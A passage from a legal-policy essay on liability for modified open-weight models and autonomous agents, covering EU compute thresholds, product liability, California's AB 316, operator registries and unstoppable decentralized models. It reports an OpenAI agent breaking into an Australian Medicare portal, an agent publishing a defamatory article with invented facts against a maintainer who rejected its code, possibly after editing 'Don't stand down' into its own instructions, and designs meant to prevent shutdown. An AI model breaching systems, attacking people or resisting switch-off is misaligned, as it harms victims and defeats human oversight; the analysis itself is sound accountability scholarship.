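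The modifier could also stop at 3.5 × 10^25 operations and add another 10^25 a year later. Together the two rounds exceed the one-third threshold, but Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether to add them up. It advises modifiers to keep a running total.

Another odd effect of a proportional rule is that the modifier in the example has none of the safety duties that a company would have if it trained a new model from scratch with the same 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That amount is well above the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and the modifier uses it to improve a model that is already stronger than the new one would be.

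The United States briefly had a stricter threshold for a different purpose. An export rule from January 2025 would have required licenses to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. It exempted models built on published weights if the added training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The modification in the example would have been too large for that exemption. In May 2025 the government moved to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

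### Why computing power is a poor measure of changed risk

All these thresholds measure how much work the modifier did. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that the law treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, when it changes what the model is. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it alters the limits on a model's behavior, the risks the model poses and the settings it suits. These changes need not be proportional to the computing used.

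Zhang identifies four patterns of risk from fine-tuning: compounded bias, capabilities that spill over, a mismatch between the model and its setting, and responsibility split among several parties. The mismatch could arise if a children's clinic started using a hospital's model that was fine-tuned on data from adult patients. The model would be no more powerful than before, and the fine-tuning might have cost a few hundred dollars.

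Hacker and Holweg also cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. They add that a compute threshold misses changes that involve no training, such as new standing instructions or a connection to a database of sensitive documents. For an autonomous agent, these changes to the harness may matter more than changes to the weights.

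The argument for the computing threshold is that people can apply it. A small company can usually work out how much computing it used, but it may lack the staff to measure how the model's risks have changed. The Commission calls computing an imperfect proxy and says its approach may change.

Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft guidelines, propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a short risk review. A modifier would become the provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review indicated major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally create no duties, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. This rule suits the pharmacy case better, since the modifier removed the model's refusals on purpose and any honest review would have revealed this. But people with bad intentions would ignore the rule, as they would a duty to register.

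Zhang would base responsibility on each party's ability to control the risk. Whoever fine-tunes a model would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for the data, and have to disclose risks and keep records, which would help a victim prove which party caused the harm. Zhang thinks the AI Act has begun to take this approach through its rules on substantial modification. That reading seems generous, because the one-third threshold almost entirely ignores control over risk.

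The Commission may already be able to hold that a modifier who uses little computing becomes a provider if the modification is dangerous. Its guidelines call the computing threshold "indicative" and make a significant change in systemic risk the test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original's computing. A modifier who relied on that sentence could fairly complain if the Commission later took the broader view.

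### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to penalize providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

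The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The office has a large task for its size; its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

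Some requests concerned agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report that the office wanted more information than the two companies had volunteered, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. They may disagree partly because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. In one of the incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment.

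A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could end European use of a model that runs on a company's own servers, but for an open-weight model it would end only the lab's own distribution. The power closes the accountability gap for the lab, which would still have to pay any fine, but leaves the incapacitation gap open.

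The EU amended the Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the changes postpone most duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the amendments, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If one company makes the model and an unrelated company builds the agent, national authorities generally supervise the agent.

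The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, deals with control more carefully than the one-third threshold does. It bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images because the provider didn't take reasonable precautions. According to its preamble, a provider that retains "effective control", for instance through a website, might have to monitor misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

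A provider of an open system must take precautions before release, like any other provider, but has fewer duties afterwards because it can do less. The preamble calls for precautions that withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", but doesn't specify whether a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning counts as significant. If it does, a provider of open weights would have little reason to make its safeguards resistant to the most common way of removing them.

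### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, and the Commission's guidelines state that they don't apply to liability law. For many injuries, the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, will be more useful. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

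The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software comes on a device or runs in the cloud. It is less certain whether a bare set of weights counts, because the directive doesn't treat information, such as mere source code, as a product. Like source code, weights do nothing on their own, but they determine nearly everything an AI system does.

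Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. In a European version of the pharmacy case, the customer's injury would be a type of harm the directive covers, but the pharmacy couldn't use the directive to claim for its overwritten business records.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. A lab that skipped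 tests required by the AI Act might face a presumption that its product was defective, although courts would first have to accept that the duty to test is a product safety requirement.

Control matters most for defects that arise after a product reaches the market. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist then. It loses this defense if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was still "within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it makes, authorizes or consents to a change, or if it is able to supply updates. A lab that runs a model on its own servers would therefore be responsible for a defect introduced by a later update, such as a change that made the model encourage self-harm.

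A lab that publishes weights gives up much of this control and with it much of the responsibility for later defects. It remains liable for defects present at release. A court might expect it to publish a corrected version, since it still can, but it wouldn't be liable for someone's choice not to install it. This works better than the crypto tests that end a duty outright, because the lab can't escape liability for defects the model already had by releasing it.

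An open license gives everyone permission to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the lab has authorized every modification and remains in control of all of them. That would stretch the word "control" a long way. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible. This suggests a narrower reading, but a license grants actual permission, and no court has decided the question.

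### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer under the directive. Courts look first to product safety rules for a definition of "substantial". If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and either creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

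This test depends on the danger a modification creates rather than the computing power it uses, so a modification costing $2.50 could qualify. Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. That would be a sensible simplification if combined with their own risk review, but under the Commission's one-third threshold it would free almost every modifier from liability as a manufacturer, including those who had made a safe model dangerous.

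The reference to foresight gives labs a reason to assess risks less thoroughly. If a lab predicts in its risk assessment that people will strip the model's safeguards, a modifier who does so could argue that the change was not substantial because the manufacturer foresaw it. A lab that did a more thorough assessment would then find it harder to argue that somebody else had become the manufacturer. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the lab had dealt with the danger in its assessment or only mentioned it.

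### A hobbyist's model in a company's product

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon fine-tunes an open-weight model to read prescriptions and posts the new version online for free under an open-source license. The hobbyist collects no data. A company in Milan builds the model into a home pill dispenser, which it starts selling in February 2027. The model misreads a dose, and a user ends up in hospital.

The hobbyist isn't a provider under the AI Act's guidelines because the modification used far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The hobbyist also isn't liable under the directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The company is liable because it manufactured the dispenser, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components even if it got them for free. The user doesn't have to show that the company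 was careless, and the company can't defend itself by blaming the hobbyist.

This seems the right result. The company chose the model, could have tested it on real prescriptions, earns money from the dispenser and can buy insurance. The hobbyist could not have known that the model would be used to measure out medicine.

The hobbyist would lose this protection by selling the model or by supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data were used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The hobbyist could then be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, along with the company, and the user could claim the full amount from either.

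The user might also sue the lab that trained the base model, if the lab released it commercially. The lab would say that the hobbyist's fine-tuning caused the defect. Hacker and Holweg point out that keeping the base model lets someone run the same test on both versions. If the base model reads the same prescription correctly and the fine-tuned model doesn't, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. With open weights, the user's own expert could run this comparison without the lab's cooperation.

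If the user had downloaded the hobbyist's model directly, there would be no company to sue. Unless the original model was itself defective, the user would have no claim under the directive and would need to prove carelessness under national law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law for claims of that kind, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a duty of care, the court would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant disproved it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

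Claims based on carelessness therefore still fall under 27 different national laws. This matters most when nobody sold the system that caused the harm. In a European version of the pharmacy case, the operator ran the agent without selling it, and the modifier may have given the model away outside any business. The customer could use the Product Liability Directive against the lab only if the lab had released the model commercially and the court accepted that the weights were a product and defective from the start. To claim against the modifier and the operator, if they could be found, the customer would have to prove fault without the presumption that the withdrawn directive would have offered.

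## Autonomous agents with a person or company behind them

An injured customer has to identify an agent's operator before suing it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, and it was clear whose agent it was once the breach became known. But in February 2026, when an agent built with OpenClaw, a free open-source harness, published an attack on the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh, he did not know who was running it.

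### The Medicare breach

The Australian agent had the task of researching medical spending and ran on an internal OpenAI model. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), that model lacked some of the safeguards on the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

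Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and made the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to".

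In the Medicare breach, OpenAI controlled the model, the task, the safeguards and the agent's access to the internet. Services Australia controlled only the security of its own server, which had a flaw. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a separate breach at Hugging Face was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). The same reasoning applies to the Medicare case. The remaining disputes were over when OpenAI should have known about the breach, whom it should have told, and what Australia could do in response.

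OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company could have searched those runs earlier, but apparently nobody had looked for this kind of behavior until the Hugging Face breach prompted the review.

OpenAI took 29 more days to tell Australia, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*,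 called the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate", but also found that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking better than an incident of this kind.

The review recommends that Australia consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day deadline, the usual one under California's SB 53, starting on 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Such a deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts to run only when the company notices the incident. A duty to monitor agents while they run would address that delay.

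Australia has few remedies under existing law. A civil claim would recover little, since the known losses are mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But Australia's basic offense of unauthorized access to data requires that the accused meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorized. A prosecutor can attribute that intent and knowledge to a company that authorized or permitted the conduct, even tacitly, but this is difficult when no employee seems to have known about the break-in until weeks later.

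This probably explains why the review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offense, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. Australia already has such an offense for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Applied to AI, the rule would let a court convict a company for poor precautions without asking what anyone intended. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November and plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

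### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were receiving so many poor AI-written contributions that they began to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show they understood it. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a request to change the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Shambaugh closed the request.

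The agent responded by researching Shambaugh online and publishing a 1,100-word article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the article also presented invented details as fact. He points out that no central company could switch off such agents, because they run on a mix of commercial and open models and free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

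The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a follow-up post on The Shamblog. The statement describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own files) and used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

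| Who controlled it? | Medicare breach | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training | OpenAI | Several model makers |
| The harness | OpenAI | OpenClaw's developers, for the standard version |
| The agent's instructions | OpenAI | The operator, and perhaps the agent itself |
| Stopping the agent | OpenAI | The operator |
| Removing what it published | Not applicable | The operator or GitHub, which hosted the blog |
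| The fullest records | OpenAI | The operator |

The operator gave the agent little supervision. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God". The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had been added. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes text inviting the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written the line itself. After the article appeared, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running.

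Outsiders can't check most of this. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 percent that a human pretending to be an agent wrote it. His best evidence of autonomy, which he posted on The Shamblog before the operator appeared, is the agent's activity log. It shows 59 hours of continuous activity, with the article published eight hours in. That makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an order from the operator, who could have messaged the agent at any time.

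Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the article, since harassment now takes little effort either way. But it matters a great deal in a lawsuit. An operator who ordered the article would be responsible for it, just as someone who hired a ghostwriter would be. If the operator never saw it, Shambaugh would need a different legal argument.

### The agent as a tool

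The simplest theory treats an AI system as its owner's instrument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard from Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

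Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

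The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company that could blame its software would have a strong reason to replace its staff with software. However, the tribunal relied on a duty that a business already owes to customers who depend on the business's statements, and Air Canada had chosen to offer those customers the chatbot. MJ Rathbun's operator had no such relationship with Shambaugh. If an agent is a tool, a court should examine its operator's conduct, but the court must still find something wrong with that conduct.

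### Employees and dangerous animals

Another approach compares the operator to an employer, who is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs on the job even if the employer supervised carefully. Extending that rule to AI agents would help victims, but courts would need a new way to decide what falls within an agent's job. With people, courts often ask whether the employee was trying to serve the employer. An agent that defames someone who rejected its code might be pursuing its assigned task or doing something unrelated, and it isn't clear that courts should decide by looking at its purpose.

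In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the economics of delegation to explain the limits of comparing AI agents to employees. Employers keep employees honest with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, which may work poorly on software that doesn't need a salary and acts faster than a person can follow. MJ Rathbun's account similarly argued in its own defense that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions. But an operator can also shut an agent down completely and immediately, a power no employer has over an employee, so the comparison may excuse operators too readily.

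Negligent supervision would make the operator liable for their own carelessness. The evidence against MJ Rathbun's operator is fairly strong, since the operator told the agent not to ask for guidance and didn't read the article. OpenAI ran an agent with reduced safeguards and access to the live internet, and took almost two months to notice what it had done. But Shambaugh wasn't physically injured, so negligence law would help him much less than it would help the pharmacy's customer.

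Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether the person or company behind an agent took reasonable care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. That seems reasonable for an experimental model that can hack and has internet access, but it would be harsh on someone whose agent mostly fixes bugs in chart software.

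The traditional rule for pets offers a compromise. A dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if the owner had reason to know that this dog was dangerous. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have been strictly liable for any second attack, because the first gave ample warning, but the rule would not have helped Shambaugh, who was the target of the first. The rule also assumes that the owner still has the same dog. The operator kept switching models, and could have argued that one model's behavior gave no warning about the next.

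### Judging people by what their agents do

Many legal rules depend on a state of mind. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that because today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, a person who delegates a task to one may escape any rule that requires intent. They propose that courts apply objective standards to the people and organizations that build and use AI. A court could ask whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk, or it could treat the program as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Replacing a human agent with an AI one shouldn't reduce the care a person owes to others.

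Defamation law shows how the loophole works. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person generally has to prove only carelessness. If a court decided that Shambaugh had become a public figure in the debate over AI contributions, he might lose even though the article contained falsehoods, because the agent had no knowledge in the legal sense and the operator says they never read the article. Under an objective standard, the court would instead ask whether a reasonable person would let an agent publish articles about real people without anyone reading them first.

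This is also the most useful of the theories for the Medicare breach, and Australia's "failure to prevent" option is a version of it. But to protect free debate, courts made defamation hard for public figures to prove, and a looser rule for AI would expose people who use it to help them write to liability. There is even more reason to ask what a defendant knew in criminal cases, where the punishment can be prison. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is therefore easier to accept for compensation and for fines on companies than for jailing an operator.

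A court also needs a point of comparison to decide what is "reasonable". MJ Rathbun's operator might look normal compared with other people who ran OpenClaw in early 2026, many of whom left their agents unsupervised for days. Holding the operator to the standard of a careful editor would be much stricter, and would probably end this use of agents.

### What AB 316 forbids a defendant to argue

California closed part of the loophole with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". In the pharmacy case, this would cover the lab, the modifier and the operator. It may not cover the volunteer, because the statute defines AI as a system that infers how to produce outputs, and a harness without a model doesn't infer anything.

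The law stops defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but leaves the rest of the case unchanged. The customer still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. An operator can therefore argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did, which is nearly the same argument except that it depends on evidence. An operator who had seen the agent probe other companies' systems the week before would struggle to make it.

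AB 316 also lets each defendant present evidence that somebody else was at fault, but it doesn't specify how to divide the blame. California's general rule, from 1986, applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and comparative fault to pain and suffering. Juries can assign shares of the fault to people who aren't in the lawsuit.

Suppose the pharmacy's customer has $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and a jury values the pain and suffering at $100,000. The jury finds the operator 70 percent at fault, the modifier 20 percent and the lab 10 percent, but nobody can find the operator or the modifier. The lab owes the full $40,000 plus a tenth of the $100,000, or $50,000 in total. The customer goes uncompensated for the other $90,000. The lab also has a strong incentive to blame the operator, who isn't there to dispute it.

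### Keeping operators findable

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, holding operators liable and tracing ownership, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. Researchers had already been working on the technical side. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan, Kolt and colleagues considered identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what an agent does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group, adds the idea of binding an agent to the legal identity of a person or company.

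An identifier could work somewhat like a car's license plate. The operator proves their identity to a trusted registrar, which issues a credential for the agent. When the agent opens an account or submits code, the website checks that the credential is valid without learning the operator's name. If the agent harms somebody, the victim can ask a court to order the registrar to reveal that name. Compulsory registration would require every operator to get a credential before deploying an agent.

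GitHub already allows accounts for automated programs if a human takes responsibility for them, but it mainly asks that human for a valid email address. With a stronger credential, Shambaugh could have known within hours that somebody was accountable, even if a judge had to decide whether he could learn who it was.

Logs would help investigators establish what happened after an incident. MJ Rathbun's operator had the fullest set and could have edited or deleted it. Each model company had records of only part of the agent's activity, because the operator kept switching between companies. A shared identifier would let an investigator combine those records.

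### Privacy and evasion

The logs of a personal agent may contain its user's emails, medical questions and bank details. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of exposing private information and of giving too much power to the companies that would hold the records. Some people, such as a dissident who uses an agent to publish documents, also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Keeping the name with a registrar protects that person from the public, but not from a hostile government or a thief who breaks into the registrar.

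South Korea's experience with human users suggests some of the risks. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts and noting that some users had moved to foreign websites. A registry for agents could hold less information, and it wouldn't cover what people write themselves, but it could fail in similar ways.

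Malicious operators would ignore a duty to register, as malicious modifiers would, and anyone can edit an open-source harness to leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse to deal with agents that lack one. This would work for a bank or GitHub, where an agent needs permission to do business, but it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Services Australia and the pharmacy, because they got in without permission. An agent could also pose as a human, and to prevent this, a website would have to check the identity of its human users too.

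Identifiers therefore work best with careless operators. MJ Rathbun's operator may well have been careless, since the agent had its own accounts and openly presented itself as an AI. Careless operators may also cause a large share of the harm, because an unsupervised agent can hurt people without its operator intending it.

### Suing an operator nobody can name

Even without these reforms, a victim in the United States can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to reveal who that person is. Shambaugh could have sought login records from GitHub, and payment records from the model companies if he could find out which ones the operator had used. He found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it soon stopped being active on GitHub.

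A lawsuit might have failed anyway. Courts usually require evidence strong enough to support the claim before they allow an anonymous speaker to be identified. Calling somebody insecure is an opinion, which isn't defamation, so Shambaugh would have had to rely on the article's invented facts. He would also have had little chance of collecting damages from GitHub, because federal law protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post.

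The pharmacy's customer would have an easier time, since a break-in isn't protected speech and the hosting company rented out the computers. In California the customer would have two years to sue and three more to identify the operator and deliver the papers. If the operator paid by credit card, one court order to the hosting company might be enough to identify them. If the operator used a stolen identity and paid in cryptocurrency, the company couldn't name anyone. The company would owe the customer nothing unless it had been careless, for example by ignoring earlier complaints.

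Finding the operator might not get the customer paid. OpenAI can afford to compensate almost anyone its agents injure, but a hobbyist with a rented computer may have no savings and no insurance that covers a break-in. The customer would then have only the harder claim against the lab.

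## Agents and models that run on networks no one can switch off

OpenAI could switch off the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and the operator of MJ Rathbun could have switched that agent off too. Some developers have tried to remove that option by building agents that pay for their own computing and take no instructions from an operator. Others have trained large models on computers owned by dozens of separate contributors, which makes it less clear who could stop the training or who is accountable for the result.

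### Spore.fun's self-funding agents

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, a marketplace for computing power, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. They wanted agents to earn their own money and create further agents, with no human in control after the start. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the project through the original agent's social media posts, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers.

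Each agent combines a language model with ElizaOS, a free harness. It starts by issuing a "meme coin", a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and promoting it on the social network X. The agent uses the proceeds, held in a cryptocurrency wallet, to rent computing on Phala's network. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The keys to the wallet stay inside, so the computer's owner can't take the money.

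If the agent's coins reach a total value of $500,000, the program creates at least one successor with its own wallet and coin, and randomly changes settings such as how often the successor posts. An agent that misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, is supposed to shut itself down. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

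People remained involved throughout. Speculators supplied the agents' income, and holders of the agents' coins could vote on proposed traits for successors. When automated traders began buying up new coins the moment they appeared, the developers rewrote the launch procedure. X could limit an agent's posts or suspend its account. Strangers on X repeated an insult so often that it filled an agent's stored memory and the agent began to repeat it. If the agent had defamed somebody this way, a court would have had to divide the fault between the developers and the strangers.

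The developers could also end any agent at will with a "kill switch". Spore.fun therefore shows that an agent can pay its own running costs for months, but not that its developers had lost control of it.

### INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with volunteers' computers. Prime Intellect was a modifier, because it started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. Contributors' computers used the current version of the model to attempt math and programming problems, and sent in the answers. Validators checked that each contributor had used the right model. Prime Intellect's cluster then adjusted the weights to make successful answers more likely, and sent the new version to the contributors for the next round.

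The contributors did about four and a half times as much computing as the central cluster. But Prime Intellect chose the problems, ran the program that assigned work, and could expel contributors who submitted bad answers. It could also have ended the run by switching off its cluster. Once it published the finished weights, it was in the same position as any other open-weight lab.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in 2026, came closer to shared training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 contributors took part, with no more than 20 adding to the model in any round. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so people with ordinary home computers could not realistically take part.

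Each contributor trained its own full copy of the model for about 20 minutes, then uploaded a compressed summary of the changes to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare. A validator measured whether these changes improved the model's predictions and selected the best. Every contributor then applied the average of the selected changes, so all the copies matched again. If one contributor left, another could take its place.

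The developers, the company Covenant AI and its research partners, still steered the run. They chose the training text and the model's design. When fewer contributors took part than planned, they changed the schedule that controls how far each training step alters the weights. When progress stalled, they reduced the effect of each round's changes. They also did the final training for conversation themselves and released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them.

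A regulator could probably identify a responsible party easily. Estimated by the usual formula, the main training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is above the European Union's rough threshold for a general-purpose model and about a twentieth of the level at which it presumes systemic risk. If the release was commercial, Covenant AI would be the natural provider, no matter how many others supplied the chips.

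### The dispute over Bittensor

Covenant AI coordinated its contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people with tokens for AI work, but quit the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people managed the keys for upgrading Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects.

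Steeves denied the next day that he could suspend payments, and said he had only sold tokens as any other holder could. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he didn't respond to the allegation about the upgrade keys. Dare was a party to a commercial dispute, so his account needs some caution. But even if the three people acted independently, a court that wanted to change Bittensor's software could start with them.

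### The "No-Off Problem"

Both training runs gave contributors complete copies of the weights. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers a different design, in which each participant holds only a piece of the model. People who supply computing for training receive a share of the ownership, and users pay for access. Nobody may take a complete copy, because anyone who had one could offer the model more cheaply elsewhere, and the shares would lose their value.

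Such a model would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of the design. To stop a dangerous model, the participants would have to withdraw their computers at about the same time. Each would lose income by leaving, and that income would attract replacements. Outsiders could try to sabotage training by joining and submitting bad updates, but good checks would block those updates. The last resort might be to disrupt the communications network.

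Long works at Pluralis Research, which is trying to make this design practical. In Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), *Unextractable Protocol Models*, its researchers address an attacker who repeatedly leaves and rejoins under new names to collect all the pieces. They regularly alter the pieces so that those from different times don't fit together. If one piece ends with a table of weights V and the next begins with a table U, they choose a random table T that has an inverse, and replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The changes cancel:

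(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

The model therefore gives the same answers, but an old V no longer fits a new U. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who tried to repair the mismatch with further training needed at least 60 percent of the text required to train the model from scratch. The tested models had about half a billion and one billion parameters, making them much smaller than Covenant-72B.

However, switching off a model of this kind might not take everyone's agreement. If it has ten pieces and every holder of the third piece leaves before passing it on, the model stops working. The authorities would only need to reach all the holders of one piece, which is easier than reaching every participant. They would still have to find out who those holders were, and the design hides this by assigning pieces at random.

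Long argues that the design would reduce overall risk. Outsiders could know what text went into the model, and no one could strip its safeguards without collective approval. That is an advantage over an open-weight release, but less clearly one over a model on a single company's servers, because the company can switch its model off and the people approving changes under Long's design would be earning money from the model's use.

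### Hu and Rong's six layers

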